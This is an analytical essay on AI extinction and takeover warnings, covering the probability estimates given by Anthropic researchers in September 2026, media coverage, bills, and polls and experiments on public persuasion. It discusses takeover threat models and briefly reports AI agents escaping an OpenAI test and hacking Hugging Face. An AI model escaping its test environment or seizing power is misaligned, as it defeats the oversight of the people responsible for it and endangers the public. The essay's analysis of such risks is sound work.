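Such projects might exist. Greenblatt thinks some measures that would not stop a takeover in the long run could reduce deaths along the way, for example if a rogue AI started a pandemic. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases. These measures would help little against AI systems that already had complete power and were about to boil the oceans, but they could help much more while AI systems were still fighting for control, or if people used AI as a weapon.

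The choice of outcome also affects the argument about whether to stop AI development. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people want AI's benefits, and he doesn't think they should give those up to avoid a possible but very uncertain extinction. But a dictatorship, or a takeover that most people survived, would also be harmful, so someone might accept his reasoning about extinction and still favour a shutdown.

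Greenblatt disputes the claim that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, though he doesn't think the answer should change most people's actions. A false statement about the chance of death is still false even if it doesn't affect what the speaker does. Listeners may also have different values from a speaker who cares mostly about the next billion years. A parent who mainly wants their children to survive needs an accurate answer, because they could make different choices after hearing that a takeover had a 25% chance of killing everyone than after hearing that it almost certainly would.

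## The September 2026 warnings from Anthropic researchers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage that gives a language model its basic abilities. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of his thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

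Researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

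On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. In a statement about the appointment, he warned that humanity could permanently lose control of superintelligent AI.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Two Axios articles from the same week gave totals of over 110 million and over 115 million views. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the count had passed 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. View counts include repeat views, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

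Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in two days. Coxon's warning may have spread further because of Hubinger's support, public anger about data centres, and a July 2026 hack in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also mentions "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

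### Four different claims

| Person | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | None given | Possibly the next few years |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | 4%, 15% | Next year, next three years |

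Coxon and Hubinger both wrote about the death of every human, but only Hubinger gave a personal forecast. Coxon's best-known sentence is about what people in the industry believe, so it could be true even if they are wrong. He was clearly worried himself, and said in a CBS interview quoted by Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* that a super-advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us". But this describes an ability, and he attached no probability to it.

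Marks also wrote that concern among AI developers' employees tends to increase with seniority. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that many employees at the leading companies hold views like Coxon's but isn't sure they are a majority.

The words in Marks's brackets make his claim weaker than Hubinger's. If "similarly bad outcomes" includes permanent disempowerment, the sentence could be true even if every AI developer expected people to survive. The AI Impacts surveys combine outcomes in much the same way, but their question names disempowerment, whereas Marks didn't specify which outcomes he meant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as writing that the technology "could cause human extinction" and left out the brackets. In that version, Marks and Hubinger seem to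 be warning of the same thing.

Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if people build superintelligence without better alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. More than three billion people could survive even if most died, and his "could" also allows for a takeover that kills hardly anyone. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, nonetheless presents his statement as support for a warning of extinction. The summary beneath it is more accurate and quotes him on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

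Christiano's 4% and 15% seem to refer to that loss of control. His 2023 numbers implied that about half of takeovers would kill most people. At that rate, his 15% for the next three years would include a 7.5% chance of a loss of control that kills most of humanity, and his chance of extinction would be lower. His 15% is therefore not directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%, which is the chance that everyone dies within ten years.

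### What Hubinger's 10% covers

Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he credits Hubinger with clarity, since "kill all humans" can only mean that nobody survives.

Hubinger soon wrote in a follow-up that "the risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report that the radio station Gaydio republished. The 10% is therefore mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. He was worried that AI would build a smarter successor, and so on up to superintelligence, and he thought this was happening faster than expected.

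Hubinger does not seem to have clarified the rest. His estimate might mean that everyone is dead within ten years, or only that AI systems have taken over by then and kill everyone later. It might also include extinction caused by people who use AI to make a weapon. It is also unclear what the estimate assumes governments and companies will do. Free Press Journal describes it as the risk "absent stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown between labs", but the post as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* does not include that condition. If Hubinger meant a 10% risk without a slowdown, and saw an even chance of a slowdown that removed the danger, his overall estimate would be 5%.

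Some reports also changed the timeframe. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the 10% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", which was Coxon's timeframe. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which most readers would take to mean by September 2036. If his 10% were spread evenly over those ten years, a little over four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. He may well expect most of the danger to come later, once superintelligence exists.

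Nolan calls Hubinger's estimate close to the 10% median that AI Impacts got in 2022 when it asked researchers about losing control of AI. But Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction within ten years, while the AI Impacts question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. Hubinger was therefore considerably more pessimistic than the typical researcher in that survey.

### The chance of takeover behind a 10% chance of extinction

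Hubinger gave no estimate for AI takeover. Anyone who accepts his figure for extinction can work one out, provided they also have a view about how often a takeover would kill everyone. Leaving aside extinction by other routes, the calculation is:

chance of takeover = chance of extinction ÷ chance of extinction given takeover

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Implied chance of takeover | Takeover with survivors |
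|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 30% |

These are minimum figures, because Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%. The first row is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, and the last uses Greenblatt's original estimate. Anyone who shared both Hubinger's view of extinction and Greenblatt's view of takeover would have to believe AI systems are at least 40% likely to seize power within about a decade.

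That person would also expect more deaths than someone who thought every takeover was fatal. In the first row, a 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths. In the last row, Greenblatt's average of 50% killed gives 0.40 × 0.50 × 8 billion, or 1.6 billion. If the chance of extinction is fixed at 10%, a better chance of surviving a takeover means that a takeover must be more likely.

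The result also depends on the time limit. Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after a takeover. If Hubinger meant that everyone would be dead within the decade, fewer takeovers would qualify. If a takeover had a 15% chance of killing everyone that quickly, the implied chance of takeover would rise to 67%. If that chance were below 10%, the implied chance of takeover would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

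The implied chance of takeover is lower if some of the extinction risk comes from other causes. If two of Hubinger's ten percentage points came from people using AI to design a plague, the remaining eight would imply a 32% chance of takeover on Greenblatt's figures, instead of 40%.

Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" plainly means extinction, and nothing in his post suggests he meant AI takeover more broadly. But many people in the field use such words loosely, so a sceptical reader might suspect that he did. His 10% would then be the chance of takeover, and applying Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover would put extinction at 2.5%. Hubinger could have settled the matter by adding a sentence giving his chance of takeover.

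### Safety alarm or marketing

Outside the AI companies, many people heard a plain safety warning. Axios notes that a 10% p(doom) can express great uncertainty about a new technology when researchers use it, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and the company doesn't know how to make it safe.

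Others thought Hubinger had made a terrible blunder or was using fear to market the company. Anthropic was weeks from going public, at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. Investors might conclude that a technology capable of ending humanity must be extremely valuable. The L.A. Times also mentioned the suspicion of regulatory capture, which critics had raised about the 2023 statement too.

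In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had left before any of his equity in the company vested. He had worked there for four months, and vesting requires six. He still held equity in OpenAI, which was preparing a share sale of its own, but he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too.

His answer doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for Anthropic. The better reply in their case is the content of Hubinger's statement, since a company seeking investors would be unlikely to have a senior researcher announce that it had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build.

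Coxon's posts involved some coordination. Lambert reports that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that advocacy groups knew in advance. He calls this opportunistic use of the media and doesn't think it was a mass political campaign. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon decided to leave on his own, then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who helped spread his posts. This coordination accounts for part of his audience and is compatible with his being sincere.

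### The complaint that Coxon offered no remedy

A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's post. She complained that he named no project to shut down, proposed no legislation and published no emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called the post "vagueposting". Forlini still thought it had value, partly because it might make speaking out easier for other researchers.

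Coxon did briefly mention remedies. In the thread Calcalist quotes, he wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. He also thought that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not explain who would impose such a ban or how anyone would enforce it, so the complaint is a fair criticism of his lack of detail.

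The demand for documents is harder to assess. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about the corners it might cut later. According to Hindustan Times, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. Internal emails might have shown that a company was reckless, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That requires an argument about what goals AI systems would pursue once they had power, like the one Soares and Greenblatt have about motives and resources. Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which is a reason to fear a takeover but doesn't explain why nobody would survive one.

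The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier, and treated the posts as an admission. His title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, changes the death toll from everyone to billions. He thinks Hubinger was probably referring to a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. Newport argues that the companies could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of projected revenue, and that Congress should perhaps step in if they won't.

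Hubinger's follow-up doesn't fit that interpretation. He considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence. Newport doubts that agents of this kind can become superintelligent on their own. Newport also writes that Anthropic's researchers declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration. These mistakes don't undermine his more basic complaint that people who believe their industry has a one in ten chance of killing everyone owe the public an explanation of why they keep working in it. According to Coxon, Anthropic's answer was that its staff expect rivals to be less responsible, so they feel they must get there first.

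Lambert disagrees about the first number in the calculation, the chance of takeover. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but he thinks its uneven abilities and the need for human decisions will prevent runaway self-improvement. He would rather people debated biological risks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. He worries that the episode leaves little room for anyone who takes such dangers seriously without fearing extinction.

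### Bills and a treaty proposal

Several of the bills people discussed alongside the posts were already under way. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. CBS News describes the act as a bipartisan bill that would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

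Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies in August asking for a pause. He then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. When Coxon resigned, Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI bills in the week of the posts. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that check whether AI systems comply with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The legislature had presumably passed both bills before Coxon posted.

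Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to call for a multinational treaty on AI. His letter cited Hubinger's comments, making it the clearest case of a politician acting on the posts. Hindustan Times reported that the leaders of rival AI companies also agreed within days that it was time to slow down. President Trump responded that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail America needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

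Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

A legislator who expected most people to survive an AI takeover would have the same reasons to vote for any of the bills, including those for a kill switch or a ban on superintelligence, as one who expected extinction.

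## Experiments and polls on how extinction warnings persuade

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, a poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Warnings may have contributed to this, but convincing people that a risk is real is only one of their possible effects. They can also make people more concerned about the risk, win support for a policy, or change how much people trust the speaker. These effects can occur separately. One person might believe that AI could kill everyone but rarely think about it, while another dismisses extinction as science fiction but wants strict rules on AI to protect jobs.

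A single poll can't show whether a warning changed people's answers, because nobody knows how they would have answered without it. Randomised experiments address this by comparing people who saw a warning with similar people who did not.

### Existential-risk headlines and present harms

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 from the United States in February, 1,500 each from the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 from the United States in June.

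In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

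The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, since running many tests will produce some apparent effects by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
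| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of existential harm. The effect was small, at 0.28 points, or 7% of the range of a five-point scale.

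If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven results shows a drop, of 0.42 in May, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that defends concern about existential risk, accepts the finding but objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when announcing it.

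The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants could rate every harm highly at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

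Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as changes in "concern", but they measured perceived capability, likelihood and impact, which are closer to beliefs. Someone can rate a harm as likely and enormous without worrying about it. The evidence on beliefs is also limited, because thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe is different from expecting one, and the paper's main text doesn't report the effect on the perceived likelihood of existential harm. It also omits the results for support for AI policies and for whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, both of which the study measured.

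### Messages about extinction, jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

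Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section qualifies this, since the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. It can't show whether the messages about existential risk had a weak effect, no effect or a harmful one, because there was no control group that saw no messages. With only three messages per theme, a single bad sentence can also lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without that message, people picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

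Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but as the researchers acknowledge, there is no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI warnings.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. They could rank a message about jobs first because they already worry about jobs, in which case hearing it might change very little. An experiment from March 2024 gives some reason to suspect this. Researchers told three randomly chosen groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, even those told it could happen soon did not worry about losing their jobs. Anil Menon,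 one of the researchers, called beliefs about automation "stubborn".

### Isolating the word "extinction"

Neither Hoes and Gilardi's headlines nor Trippenbach and colleagues' messages isolate the effect of the word "extinction". Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential-risk story as one in which AI eludes human control with catastrophic consequences, so the story combines a takeover with its possible results. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about existential risk with messages about jobs and children, topics that differ from existential risk in much more than the number of deaths.

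The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% mentioned other priorities and 23%, or about 7% of the whole sample, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some who rejected it were still worried about AI, including one who feared a rogue system less than governments using AI on their own people. A warning about takeover or misuse might have persuaded them, but it might also have seemed less urgent to people who had agreed. Rethink Priorities considers it unclear whether naming extinction persuades more people than referring to severe harms in general.

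An experiment could answer this by giving everyone the same short warning, from the same researcher, with the same explanation of why AI might be dangerous. Only the outcome would change:

- AI could kill every human.
- AI could permanently take control of the world while most people survive.
- AI could cause a catastrophe, with no further detail.

A fourth group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the chances of extinction and of takeover separately, say how worried they were, give their views on specific laws and rate the researcher's honesty. They could also choose to donate part of their payment to a group working on AI safety. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

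The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in total (fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited), to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a law from 50% to 55%.

A second version should include probabilities, because an honest speaker would give different probabilities for different outcomes. Someone who accepted both Hubinger's figure for extinction and Greenblatt's view of takeover could truthfully warn of a 10% chance of extinction or a 40% chance of takeover. Extinction is the worse outcome but has the lower probability, so it isn't obvious which warning would persuade more people.

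### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied a much longer exposure than five headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

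Before and after the event, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The paper represents these ranges by their midpoints, 50% and 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

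Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Two people are too few to establish that experts react differently, but the wider pattern makes sense because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again.

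The results don't support conclusions about the general public, because the audience chose to attend and its starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers. Sceptics might have raised their answers less, or lowered them. Self-selection doesn't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later. However, 40 of the roughly 180 attendees filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results would overstate the talk's effect.

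The survey also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker wanted to hear. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors. Since the question combined extinction with disempowerment, the audience could have become more worried about either one. The 70% figure assumes that companies proceed largely unimpeded, so it isn't an overall forecast.

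### Agreement with the 2023 statement

The Harvard audience also responded to the exact text of the 2023 statement, which other pollsters had already used. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults about it a few days after it was published and adjusted the results to represent the population.

| Group | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| American adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% |
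| American voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| Harvard event, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

The last four rows come from the Harvard paper. Two groups at the same university differed by more than 50 percentage points, which shows how much the choice of respondents matters.

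Rethink Priorities also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would have answered exactly zero. Taken literally, the median implies 1.2 billion expected deaths. It is also three times the AI researchers' median for extinction and disempowerment combined. Yet 68% of people worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

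The worry question was about daily life, so the two answers don't strictly conflict. Another reason not to take the 15% literally is that the answer format probably affected it. When Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead of percentages in April 2023, 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. That survey covered shorter periods, of ten and 50 years, which may explain part of the difference, but the method of asking also affected answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates.

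### Polls on extinction, destruction and loss of control

Other polls have used their own wording. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) gave 1,770 adults a list of predictions and asked how likely each was to come true "at some point in the future". In May and June 2026 the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

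Two polls followed the September warnings. POLITICO surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a later poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI ends the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
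| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore" | 63% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

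The polls worded their questions differently, so their results don't show public belief falling from 53% to 27% and then jumping to 63%. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call it a moderate risk but not a high one, and might also deny that extinction is likely. That person would then count towards POLITICO's 63% but not towards the 27% or the 33%. The phrase "destroy humanity" could also suggest something short of everyone's death, such as the collapse of civilisation.

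It is therefore hard to know whether the September warnings changed anyone's beliefs. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) concludes that belief "rose on cue", but it compares figures from different questions. The best check would be to repeat the Yahoo/YouGov question word for word.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll comes closest to separating loss of control from destruction. It found that 63% of Americans thought AI was likely to escape human control and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 10% thought the first likely but not the second. The true share could be much higher, because some who expect destruction may think people will cause it by misusing AI they still control.

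Other answers in the same poll suggest that people had not thought the predictions through. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% expected it to become too advanced to control, so at least 24% called both predictions likely. While 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Some people may agree with almost any prediction that sounds reasonable, especially when the published answers don't include "not sure", as in this poll.

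Headlines sometimes describe belief in a risk as fear of it. POLITICO asked how great the risk was, but Common Dreams reported the result under the title *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 26% who chose "moderate" may have been afraid, or they may have believed there was a risk without feeling threatened by it.

When polls list several dangers, extinction usually ranks below more familiar ones. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a milder harm related to disempowerment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a CBS News/YouGov poll from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people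 using it to harm others.

### Support for policy without belief in extinction

People can support strict rules on AI without thinking it is likely to kill everyone. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, while 37% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain or a significant risk. At least 11% of Americans therefore favoured a pause without seeing a significant risk of extinction. Some may have chosen the pause for other reasons, because that option also described AI as already good enough.

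In focus groups held by the research firm Engagious in July 2026, participants similarly supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

How radical the public looks also depends on the answers a poll offers. POLITICO reported more support for pausing AI development (48%) than for continuing it (31%). CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop it completely. Respondents tended to prefer slowing it down, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China.

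About eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But people can want the government to prevent something they consider unlikely, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, so this doesn't prove that "loss of control" is a more persuasive warning than "extinction".

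Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners could use such support to reduce catastrophic risks indirectly. For example, public anger over chatbots and teenage suicides might lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They admit the effort might produce only age limits for chatbots. Age limits would do nothing to stop an AI takeover, so people who want to prevent a takeover may still have to explain that risk eventually.

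### Trust in the speaker

Engagious also tested different reasons for taking catastrophic risk seriously, using dial tests, in which participants record their reactions while a message plays. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face hack, and people who had regarded future dangers as conjecture now found them plausible. Most had never heard of the hack.

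This is weak evidence that an example can persuade people who don't trust the speaker, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other things between July and August, including an argument that AI makes people dumber. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

When POLITICO asked Americans directly about trust, about half thought AI company leaders sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, and 26% saw the warnings as marketing, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report. Sincerity is only one part of trust, since a listener might think Amodei is sincere but wrong, or sincere but unfit to be in charge of the technology.

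### Why agreement is weak evidence of priority or action

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue.

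The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", but the numbers don't support a claim that strong. With only two top issues, a voter might reasonably choose rent and healthcare this year while caring a lot about AI. Voters may also have answered the extinction question with no deadline in mind, and something that could happen in 300 years is less urgent than this month's bills.

Poll respondents can also agree with the 2023 statement without accepting higher taxes, slower medical research or a worse chatbot, because it doesn't mention the trade-offs of making extinction risk reduction a priority. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not mean support for specific policies, and that people might support useful policies while rejecting the statement.

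Others may believe the warnings but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who talked to the Associated Press about AI taking jobs and about the *Terminator* films, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety. The small turnout is poor evidence that people don't believe in the danger, because those who feel powerless would stay at home whether or not they expected extinction.

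Internet searches are a rough measure of unprompted public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the 2023 statement came out, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Interest in regulation rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.
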